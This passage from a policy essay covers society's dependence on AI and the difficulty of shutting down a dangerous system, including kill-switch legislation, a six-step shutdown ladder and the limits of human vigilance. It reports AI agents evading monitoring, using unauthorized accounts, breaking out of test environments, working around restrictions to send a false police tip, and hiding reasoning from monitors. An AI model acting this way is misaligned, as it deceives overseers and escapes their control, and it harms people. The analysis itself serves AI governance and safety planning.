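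Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond reported more encouraging results in *Generative AI at Work* (2025), a study of more than 5,000 customer-support agents at a software company whose AI suggested replies during chats with customers. With the AI, agents resolved about 15% more problems an hour on average, and the least experienced gained the most. During outages, agents who had used the AI still worked faster than they had before they got it, particularly if they had followed its suggestions closely. They seem to have learned from the AI what good agents say. People can evidently keep skills they gain from an AI tool, at least when it shows them how to do work that they then do themselves.

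### Colonoscopy without the AI

Doctors in Poland may have had the opposite experience. In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks through a camera for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the video. Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025 on four centres that introduced such software in late 2021. After that, the same doctors regularly worked both with and without the AI, depending on the date of the examination.

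The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before, but in only 22.4% of 648 patients after. That is a drop of six percentage points, with a plausible range of about 1.6 to 10.5. For every 1,000 patients, it would mean about 60 more people with an undetected adenoma. All 19 doctors were experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

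Lisanne Bainbridge predicted this kind of loss in 1983, but she was thinking of operators who hardly ever did the work by hand. The Polish doctors were still doing nearly half their examinations without the AI. If their skills really declined so much in three months, it was probably because they had come to expect a marker on the screen and searched less carefully when there was none.

The study was observational, so other explanations are possible. The centres carried out 795 colonoscopies in the three months before the software arrived and 1,382, with and without AI, in the three months after. Doctors may have been busier or more tired, or may have seen different kinds of patients. Even with the AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it before the software arrived. If the AI helped at all, something other than lost skill was probably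 pushing the detection rate down. The study was also too short to show whether the doctors would have recovered after a few weeks without the software.

### The return of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed several older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o. Many users protested. Some had built their working routines around GPT-4o, while others regarded it as a friend or companion and found its successor cold. Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said paying subscribers would get it back. The company permanently removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, six months after the first attempt.

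By then, OpenAI said, only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. That was still several hundred thousand people, and the percentage understates the model's popularity among those who could select it, because most people used the free version and could not. In *Please, Don't Kill the Only Model That Still Feels Human* (2026), Huiqian Lai analysed 1,482 social media posts from the campaign and found both practical dependence and emotional attachment. Lai concluded that taking away people's choice turned private complaints into a collective protest.

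The protesters had access to a newer model that could do most of the same things, so they were defending one model rather than AI in general. Oliver Sourbut had expected emotional attachment to produce this kind of resistance. It was enough to reverse OpenAI's decision when keeping the old model cost the company little and nobody was claiming an emergency, but OpenAI still removed the model six months later, with two weeks' notice.

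### One model or AI in general?

| Case | How long the system was gone | How people responded | Which dependence it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, civilian agencies | 4 weeks before the injunction | Stopped quickly; some paused work | One model |
| Claude, Pentagon | Permanent, after a 7-month phase-out | Some delayed; then switched | One model |
| ChatGPT, Italy | About 4 weeks | Evaded the block | Mostly one model |
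| ChatGPT outages, investors | Hours | Traded less | Mostly one model |
| Support software outages | Brief | Kept some of what they had learned | AI for one task |
| Colonoscopy | Individual examinations | Possibly lost skill | AI for one task |
| GPT-4o | Days, then permanently | Campaigned to restore it | One model |

In these cases, dependence on one model seems real but temporary. The Pentagon replaced its model within the year, even though Michael said it had been "solely reliant on one model". He called that reliance a mistake and now wants several suppliers, which should make the next model easier to remove.

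Seven months would still be a very long time in an emergency. The Pentagon could keep Claude running until its replacements were ready, so the interruption to its work may have been small. Suppose instead that officials had to stop a model at once and needed seven months to replace it. If the services using it were worth $5 billion a day, and other models and staff could cover 90% of its work in the meantime, the missing 10% would cost about $107 billion, slightly more than losing all of those services for 20 days.

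There is much less evidence about dependence on AI in general, because no government or large employer in these cases withdrew every model for months. At the Pentagon, this dependence was probably growing even as Claude was being withdrawn. One official told Vincent that staff had been ordered not to bring in any work they hadn't run through AI at least once. The order was meant to make them learn to use AI, but a team that follows it for years will get little practice at working without AI.

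Switching models also helps only if the replacement does not share the fault. An agency that distrusts one supplier can buy from another, but if the danger came from something common to all the leading models, such as the way companies train them, the agency would have to fall back on its own staff. The support agents might cope well. But if the Polish results do reflect lost skill, they suggest that just working alongside an AI could make staff a weaker fallback within three months.

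## Could a government or company cut off a dangerous system in time?

The Pentagon had seven months to replace Claude because it could keep the model running in the meantime. If a system were dangerous enough, somebody would have to stop it first and deal with the consequences afterwards. They would need to know where it was running and get whoever controlled the equipment to shut it down.

No single switch would be enough to cut off a dangerous system. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that companies can turn off individual servers, but powerful AI systems run across many computers. Companies are therefore experimenting with layers of defences that detect suspicious behaviour, stop agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) and shut down the resources they need. Researchers do not yet know whether people could stop a system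 designed to evade them.

### Who holds which switch

A model's developer may not control the computers it runs on. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide for policymakers from Georgetown University, describes switches at many levels, each with its own owner. Each level offers narrow and broad actions. A network operator can block one address or disconnect many, and a data centre operator can disconnect one chip or the whole building. Broader actions do more collateral damage. Before ordering a shutdown, officials therefore have to work out where the trouble is coming from, how to stop it with the least disruption, and whom to call.

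*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), arranges the switches as a ladder of six steps. The first three columns below summarize that ladder, and the last shows what else each step might stop.

| Step | Who can take it | Why it might fail | What else might stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect the problem | Developer or the company using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely | Nothing |
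| 2. Disconnect the system voluntarily and cancel its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | It has access that nobody knows about | Services that share those accounts |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on other people's computers | Every service that uses the model |
| 4. Shut down the data centre | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time | The building's other customers |
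| 5. Force a network disconnection | Network carriers, internet exchanges and shared data centres | Officials have to reach many companies, and their legal powers are untested or unsuitable | Other traffic on the same connections |
| 6. Cut off grid electricity | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the building running, or the system uses computers abroad | The building's other customers, and perhaps its neighbours |

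Colgan and colleagues list the government only for the last step, cutting the power, which they put last because it is the least precise and most expensive response. For the earlier steps, the government has to persuade private companies to act or find a law that lets it order them to. Colgan and colleagues also see signs that AI agents in tests may already be able to get past monitoring, and say that some have used accounts their operators did not know about.

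The dependence argument mostly concerns step 3, because shutting down a widely used model would take it away from every hospital and utility that uses it at once. Steps 4 and 6 stop only the copies in one building, along with everything else running there. Many data centres rent space to dozens of companies, so turning one off to stop a dangerous agent could also cut a hospital off from its records.

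### The Brown University scenario

Colgan and colleagues imagine a moderately capable system running on identifiable computers. They chose this over an emergency that threatens civilization, in which officials might simply ignore the legal obstacles. In their scenario, a mid-sized company licenses a leading model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in a rented part of a data centre. The original developer has no control over the adapted version or its hardware. Over several weeks, the agent gains unauthorized access to a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospital systems, and starts extracting money from them. The company's own monitoring shows nothing wrong.

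In this scenario, the developer cannot stop the agent, and the company does not know that it should. More generally, the white paper gives four reasons why the earlier steps might fail: the developer is unwilling to act, the developer is unable to act, somebody or something has compromised the controls, or people cannot agree quickly enough that the system is out of control. A capable system might cause several of these at once by deceiving or pressuring the people in charge, so it would be a mistake to treat them as independent.

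Colgan and colleagues conclude that if the United States decided tomorrow to cut the power to an escaped AI, neither federal nor state officials could do so both quickly and lawfully. They think that if the companies involved won't act voluntarily, the realistic option is to go through the courts.

Researchers have identified five ways in which an order to cut the power could fail. One is that the agent may be hard to find, because running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so many smaller and less visible sites could host it. Another is on-site backup power, which kept data centres running in two recent events after they lost their grid connection. Backup generators kept nuclear reactors safe during the Iberian blackout, but the same kind of equipment would keep a dangerous system running. The generators would eventually run out of fuel, though perhaps not for a day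 or more. Several legal and institutional uncertainties would delay the shutdown further.

The white paper covers only what US authorities can do at home, not coordination between countries or controls built into the models. It also assumes that the agent could not quickly re-establish itself elsewhere, although it says that some agents seem able to. If an agent can move faster than people can detect it and issue an order, cutting the power is unlikely to work.

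That assumption makes the scenario easier than it might be, yet a lawful power cut would still be slow, which is worrying. The scenario is unusually hard in another way, because the owner has no idea what the system is doing. A system that vital services depended on would probably come from a well-known supplier with contracts, customers and large data centres, so officials would have little trouble finding it. They would be more likely to hesitate to shut it down, because so many services would stop.

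### How much does a delay matter?

If a system has already done half of its damage, stopping it can prevent only the other half. Suppose the harm H would build up evenly over T days, and D days pass before the system stops. The lowest credence that justifies stopping then rises from C / H to:

C / (H × (1 − D/T))

For example, suppose that a dangerous system would do $1 trillion of damage over 30 days, and that stopping it costs $10 billion:

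| Days before it stops | Harm prevented | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 trillion | 1% |
| 15 | $500 billion | 2% |
| 27 | $100 billion | 10% |

The delay includes the time it takes to notice the problem, agree on a response and carry it out. In the Brown scenario, several weeks pass before anyone knows there is a problem, and a faster switch would not shorten that time. Waiting has some value because people may learn more about whether the system is dangerous. A delay of a few days might add little harm if most of the damage would come at the end, but nobody could safely assume that in advance.

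### Local and global cut-offs

Michael Vermeer, a senior physical scientist at the research organization RAND, thinks the technical difficulty of cutting off a system depends heavily on scale. Hall quotes him in *What even is an AI kill switch?* as saying that a local cut-off is "probably technically trivial", since "you literally unplug a cable", but that a global one would be "an almost impossible thing to do". He believes local measures could be enough for the incidents that had occurred by September 2026.

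Vermeer made a preliminary study of three responses to a rogue AI that had already spread around the world: high-altitude electromagnetic pulses, a global internet shutdown, and specialized AI tools to fight it. An electromagnetic pulse can wreck power grids and electronics, and shutting down the internet would stop payments and much else. Either could be extremely harmful even if no service depended on the AI, because people depend on electricity and communications.

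Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates cases in which regaining control would be "extremely costly" from those in which it would be impossible. Cutting off a global system could fall into either group. No emergency plan can help once control is impossible to regain, so Gruetzemacher wants immediate investment in resilience to limit what such an AI could attack. He also argues that research has focused almost entirely on preventing a loss of control and neglected how to respond to one.

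Companies might not use a shutdown switch even if it works. Vermeer told Hall that they would have little incentive to, because shutting down a system would disrupt their operations and hurt their competitive position. This supports the dependence argument more directly than his doubts about a global cut-off do. A company that expects to lose customers or get complaints from hospitals has a reason to delay a shutdown, even one that is technically simple.

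A system could be designed to stop unless somebody keeps it running. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, suggests that each data-centre chip could require a message from the authorities every minute and stop working if none came. Nobody would have to reach the data centre to turn the system off. But a fault in the messaging system could stop every service that used those chips, much as one faulty CrowdStrike update crashed millions of computers. The authorities would still have to decide when to stop sending the message.

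Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, thinks of a kill switch as a collection of ways to stop, isolate or safely degrade a system. Hall reports his view that companies without the right policies "have no prayer". This seems right, especially for vital services, because a hospital can hardly wait until the system is shutting down to work out which functions it can do without.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

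The US government has already cut off advanced models. According to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Congressman Ted Lieu's office, the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of their hacking abilities. This was much easier than in the Brown scenario because the models had a known developer.

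Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, want a law specifically for cutting off dangerous AI systems. On 23 July 2026, they introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power at US cloud prices. It applies to companies that operate such a system, or a product that incorporates one, and make it available to others. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security could revise these definitions.

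The department would have to write rules requiring each covered company to be able to:

- stop the model from producing outputs;
- end users' access to it;
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that pose a risk;
- shut the system down.

A company would also have 15 days to report a "covered incident" after becoming aware of it. Four kinds of event count as one:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
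- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million of economic damage.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure or gaining unauthorized access to its own weights.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown, after determining that an incident had occurred and consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. A forecast of danger would not be enough, but the incident would not have to involve deaths. Concealment or interference with a shutdown would also count.

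The company would have to obey as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and confirm that it had complied. It would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but asking would not suspend the order. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. These rules would address part of the delay that Colgan and colleagues describe, because officials would not have to win in court before the company had to act.

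Violations would carry fines of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for breaking the emergency rules. A company that earns $500 million a year from its model takes in about $1.4 million a day, so it could hardly afford to defy an order. A company that earns $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day and might find it cheaper to pay the fine than to stop, at least until the Attorney General persuaded a court to intervene.

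The 15-day deadline also looks long. In the example of damage spread over 30 days, a company would not have to tell the government until half the damage was done. The department might hear about an incident from someone else, but the companies running the models are usually best placed to notice one first.

The bill excludes incidents that occur during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the sponsors cite the July breach of the AI platform Hugging Face as a reason for the bill, though the breach began inside such a test and involved an unreleased model. The bill might also fail to cover the Brown scenario. A mid-sized company would probably earn less than $500 million from its adapted model, and the original developer would have no control over it. The rules could perhaps require developers to keep a way of stopping the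 copies they license, but the text does not clearly require this.

More broadly, Colgan and colleagues think current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision. H.R. 9917 is somewhat better because it requires companies to have the technical means to stop a system. But it gives the government no new way to stop one if the company that runs it has lost control.

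### What would happen to the services that use it?

Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, Homeland Security would have to consider requiring companies to be able to move "an operation dependent on such technology" to a backup system or an earlier version. When writing the rules, it would also have to consider the risk that slowing, restricting or shutting down a system could disrupt critical infrastructure.

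These clauses address the problem without solving it. The department would have to consider a backup requirement but could decide against one. The clause about critical infrastructure also applies when the department writes its rules, and the section on emergency orders does not repeat it. An emergency order must be proportionate to "the nature and immediacy" of the incident. A sensible Secretary would surely ask which hospitals were about to lose the system, but the text does not require it.

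The bill also puts its duties on the companies that sell AI, but many of the backups would have to be at the organizations that use it. An AI company can keep an old model available, but it can't make sure a power company's dispatchers stay practiced at doing the work themselves. A utility that bought a model only for its own use would not be a covered company, so the bill would not require it to have a fallback.

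An earlier version of the model might be the easiest replacement. The services' software already worked with it, and the developer would only need to keep it ready to run. OpenAI promised to bring back GPT-4o about a day after withdrawing it in August 2025, which suggests that going back can be quick. But the older model might share the new one's fault, as the NATS backup did. The longer the fault had gone unnoticed, the further back people would have to go for a safe version.

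Users would also need some warning. Under the bill, a company that receives an order must tell its users about it and how it might affect them, "to the extent practicable", but there is no minimum notice period. A hospital might learn of the order only when the system stopped responding. A guaranteed hour's notice would give its staff time to switch to paper. But that hour would also let the dangerous system in the earlier example do about $1.4 billion more damage, and would give a system that resisted being stopped time to react.

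Under the loss-of-control definition, an AI that disobeyed its operator while helping to run a power grid could qualify for a shutdown order before it had harmed anyone. But a power grid is one of the places where a sudden shutdown could do the most harm, so the government might be most reluctant to order one in a case where it had the clearest authority to act.

### California's earlier attempt

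SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, had a similar clause. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly, and to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk that a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure.

SB 1047 gave this duty to the developer at the moment of the shutdown, whereas H.R. 9917 gives it to a government department in advance. A department has more time to think and can ask utilities and hospitals what they need. A developer in an emergency probably knows little about how a distant water company uses its model, and might use the clause as an excuse to wait. SB 1047 also lacked H.R. 9917's clause about moving services to a backup or an earlier version. However, SB 1047 applied the duty to the particular shutdown under way, while rules written a year earlier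 might not fit the emergency.

Neither bill explains how to weigh the disruption against the danger. That may be unavoidable, since no legislature can know p, H and C in advance, but it leaves the hardest part of the decision to whoever is in charge at the time. Frazier (2026) similarly warns in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it is dangerously unclear who would use an AI kill switch, what it would shut off and when using it would be justified.

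Newsom has since moved closer to the idea, issuing an executive order in September 2026 to advance the creation of an AI kill switch. Feldgoise and colleagues mention the order among several recent proposals, including a bill in the US Senate.

H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee at the end of November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. Otherwise, supporters would have to reintroduce it in January, when Lieu would become one of the leaders of a Democratic House. The bill was competing for attention with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill on risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting that had caused a dispute over how far federal rules should override state ones. So no federal law yet required AI companies to be able to turn off their own models.

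### Britain's rejected kill switch

Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let ministers direct the shutdown of data centres or the AI systems in them (Sobel, 2026, *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*). His supporters included Conservative, Plaid Cymru and independent members. The House of Commons considered the amendment with many others on 16 June (Hansard, 2026, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*).

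To order a shutdown, a minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had helped to compromise important networks, and that this posed a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption to essential services. Data centres would have to install the equipment needed to obey an order, set up secure communications with the government and hold regular emergency exercises. The minister would have to explain any shutdown to Parliament within seven days.

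The exercises are an advantage over H.R. 9917, which requires companies to have a shutdown capability but not to rehearse using it. However, the amendment does less to address dependence. It expressly covers AI systems supplied to essential services but does not require the minister to consider what would happen to those services without them.

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, brought a similar proposal to the House of Lords. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (2026) quotes him calling it a "vital safety net" that could halt a runaway system before it compromised critical infrastructure.

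The UK government rejected the idea of an AI "kill switch" on 11 September. The Cabinet Office said that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*, 2026). It argued that blocking models in Britain would not stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere (Slashdot, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, 2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who has warned about superintelligence, agreed that an emergency switch would do little to protect Britain from superintelligences built in the United States.

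A country that acts alone to turn off an AI may bear the full cost of losing it while removing only part of the danger. Suppose that a British shutdown would cost £10 billion and that the system threatened Britain with £1 trillion of damage. If the shutdown would prevent all of the damage, it would be worth the cost if the chance of that damage were above 1%. If it would prevent only 5% of the damage, because the system continued to operate from abroad, the chance would have to be above 20%.

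But this is a weak reason to reject the power. Clement-Jones was talking about stopping a system before it could compromise British infrastructure. If that system were running in a British data centre, a local shutdown might prevent most of the damage. Vermeer's distinction applies, since a local switch can be worth having even if a global one is nearly impossible. The government would have a stronger case if it could show that its existing powers were enough. The Bill already lets ministers give directions for national security purposes, but it is not obvious that these could include shutting down an AI.

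Mark Boost, chief executive of the British cloud company Civo, welcomed the proposed powers but told ITPro that they solved only half the problem. He argued that Britain's reliance on foreign technology gave other countries "an effective kill switch" over its infrastructure. He sells a British alternative, so he has an interest in this conclusion, but the concern is plausible. In the June debate, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons technology committee, pointed out that the US government had recently withdrawn foreign nationals' access to Fable 5. A survey by the software company Proton found that 74% of businesses were worried about losing access to services. These businesses fear that somebody else will turn off a system they need, whereas the dependence argument is usually about whether people could turn off a system they fear.

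A month after rejecting the kill switch, the government proposed different powers over AI companies. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes a clause that would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to do their own testing, and impose sanctions if they refused. If an energy company or a data centre used a model, the law could cover the model's developer as a critical supplier.

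The British clause takes more account of dependence than H.R. 9917 does. The American bill selects systems by the cost of their computing power and the revenue they earn, so it would miss a cheap model that a power company could not work without. The British clause could cover that model because of who uses it. Smith objects that the British powers are too broad, that Parliament had little time to examine them, and that Britain relies on American and Chinese models whose developers may delay releasing them there. As Smith describes them, the powers are for inspecting and testing systems and would not let ministers turn one off.

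By 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham was calling for an international agreement that people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong "and step in" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require essential services to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours, had still not become law. If damage from an AI-driven attack were spread evenly over 30 days, a government that heard about it after one day could still prevent up to 97% of it, compared with up to half if it heard after H.R. 9917's 15 days. British ministers would then need a way to make the company stop the system.

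## Why might nobody be paying attention?

A kill switch works only if somebody uses it. The inattention objection is that nobody will, because the people who could stop a dangerous system will not notice the danger, or not take it seriously, until it is too late. This could be true even of a system that no hospital relies on and that an engineer could stop in a minute.

### Four steps to a shutdown

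Before people shut down a dangerous system, somebody must notice a sign of danger, judge that it is serious and persuade those with the authority to act. Those people must then act before the chance has passed. Suppose that each step has the following chance of success, given that the steps before it succeeded:

| Step | Chance |
|---|---|
| Somebody notices the sign | 0.8 |
| They judge it serious | 0.5 |
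| They persuade those with authority | 0.5 |
| Those people act in time | 0.7 |

The chance that all four succeed is:

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.14

These numbers are invented, but they show how a shutdown can be unlikely (14%) even when every step has at least an even chance. Improving the weakest steps would help most. If everyone who noticed the sign took it seriously, the overall chance would double to 28%, while perfect detection would raise it only to 17.5%.

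The calculation can mislead, since almost anything looks improbable when divided into enough steps. It also includes only one attempt to stop the system. If ten groups were watching and each had an independent 14% chance of getting the system stopped, at least one would succeed about 78% of the time. The objection therefore needs some reason why all of them would fail together.

### Public interest fades

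One possible reason is that people lose interest in a problem long before they solve it. The economist Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, called this the issue-attention cycle. At first only some experts and interest groups are alarmed. Then the public discovers the problem, often after a dramatic event, and is frightened but confident of a quick solution. When people realize what a solution would require, some become discouraged, some avoid the subject and some get bored. Eventually public attention moves to a newer problem and returns to the old one only in occasional bursts.

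Downs thought the cycle was most likely when a problem hurts a minority and comes from arrangements that benefit most people or a powerful few. AI seems to fit this description fairly well, because many people already find it useful and its worst dangers are still predictions.

Downs relied on his impression of the environmental movement. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested the idea with 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 on which the US government created, replaced or abolished an organization. Activity did come in waves, usually during or just after a peak in public concern, but it did not fall back to its old level. In the five policy areas where the comparison was possible, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it.

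A short burst of concern can therefore leave behind an agency whose staff keep watching after everyone else has stopped. But Peters and Hogwood counted reorganizations, and an agency can reorganize many times without getting better at its job. The concern also has to come before a catastrophe, because an agency set up afterward can help only with the next one.

### People overlook infrastructure that works

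People also stop noticing things that work. In *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure*, Star and Ruhleder (1996) studied a computer system meant to connect about 1,400 biologists, and used it to work out what makes something infrastructure. They describe infrastructure as something that sits inside other structures, supports tasks without being set up each time, and becomes visible when it breaks, as in a power blackout.

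They also stress that this depends on who is looking. A cook takes the water supply for granted, but a plumber works on it all day. *Now You See It* (2021), an article on the same subject, questions how much people learn about infrastructure from its failures, since constant maintenance and repair keep it going. The public may not know that a model forecasts demand for electricity, but the engineers who maintain the model will.

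This is less reassuring with AI, because even the engineers may not know about a model inside a supplier's software. If AI also takes over the maintenance, fewer people will have a reason to look.

A breakdown is also a poor warning sign, because it shows people that they need a system without showing them that it is dangerous. *If Anyone Builds It* predicts that an AI smarter than humans would hide its plans until it was too late to respond. Such an AI might provide excellent service in the meantime.

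### Watching a machine that is nearly always right

It is the job of engineers and operators to pay attention, but they are not very good at watching reliable machines. Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reviews experiments on two kinds of mistake. Complacency means checking an automated system too rarely, which happens when people have other tasks to do at the same time. Automation bias means following a machine's advice when it is wrong, or missing a problem because the machine did not point it out. Both experts and beginners make these mistakes. Simple practice does not cure complacency, and training and instructions do not prevent automation bias.

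In an earlier experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), volunteers in a flight simulator steered and managed fuel while an automatic system monitored the engines. They caught only about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, but about four fifths when it kept changing.

Newer studies with AI have found much the same. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua found that recruiters who had a very good AI put less effort into assessing job applications, and assessed them less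 accurately, than recruiters who had a worse one.

These people were looking for errors that came up several times an hour. Watching an AI for signs that it is dangerous is probably much harder, because the watcher might see nothing for years. One remedy is to plant false signs for watchers to find, as airports do by showing security staff fake weapons on X-ray screens.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

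A case from 2026 shows how long a developer can overlook its own model's actions. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune and The Business Times reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

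Public indifference cannot explain this delay, because Anthropic was running the model itself and has staff whose job is to look for such behaviour. Once it knew, it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The company took two months to complete the first of the four steps, then completed the rest.

The tip was marked as spam, and Anthropic called the overall impact minimal. Staff might well have noticed something more harmful sooner. But Claude was apparently not trying to hide, and a system that tried to would be harder to catch. There were other incidents that summer. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring.

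### Why there may be no fire alarm

People who notice a danger may still do nothing because they cannot tell whether anyone else takes it seriously. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) illustrates this with an experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley. They asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a room that filled with smoke. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. When three real students sat together, someone reported it in three of eight groups.

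If the three students in each group had decided independently, somebody would have reported the smoke in about 98% of groups. Instead, each student tried to look calm while checking how the others reacted, and saw only calm faces. Similarly, ten groups of experts watching an AI might provide far fewer than ten independent chances to stop it.

Yudkowsky observes that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door. People leave when they hear the alarm because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody will look foolish for leaving. He argues that there will be no such signal for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work), only warning signs whose meaning experts will always be able to dispute.

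Yudkowsky adds that even the people closest to a breakthrough can misjudge it. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a self-sustaining chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky picked examples in which experts were too sceptical, and he accepts that people who said a technology was decades away were often right. But he argues that the situation feels the same at the time whether the technology is near or decades away.

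One reader replied that people also obey fire alarms because they have practised since childhood. This seems to be the best answer to Yudkowsky, because it means people can make an alarm. A government could name an event in advance, set the required response, and rehearse it. The event would not have to prove that disaster was near, just as a fire alarm does not prove there is a fire. The "covered incidents" in H.R. 9917, the American kill switch bill, could work partly in this way.

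Embarrassment is probably a weaker obstacle now than in 2017. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, publicly agreed. But insiders who are equally alarmed still disagree about what the evidence means and what to do.

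### Development that outsiders cannot see

Most people cannot examine the most capable models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some models reportedly hid their reasoning or misrepresented it to satisfy the people monitoring them.

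Those sources are anonymous, so outsiders cannot check the details. The companies did not dismiss the concern in their replies. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it might hold back even if that hurt the company. Staff have also discussed keeping future models for internal use only. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." It would protect the public from misuse, but it would also prevent customers and independent researchers from finding faults.

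AI companies sometimes let outside experts investigate their work. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent part of the autumn investigating how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It published its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean that readers must take METR's judgement largely on trust. Even with access, METR and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to interpret the evidence, much of which had several plausible explanations. This supports Yudkowsky's claim that the signs will be arguable.

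Secrecy also affected what the public learned, and when. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) compares two versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, which METR read, it added that exceeding a factor of 2 was plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

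A threshold can work as an alarm only if people learn when a model may have crossed it, even if the difference between slightly under 2 and slightly over 2 is tiny. In this case, outsiders learned nearly three months later. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's central estimate that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If that estimate is right, a two-month delay like the one over the Philadelphia tip now allows as much progress as a four-month delay did before October 2025.

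Redactions do not always matter this much. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four developers, says that nothing important to its conclusions was redacted, apart from a few noted exceptions. Companies also reveal some things voluntarily. Anthropic disclosed that its staff were making heavy use of an unreleased "Model 2", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

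### Does fear decide instead?

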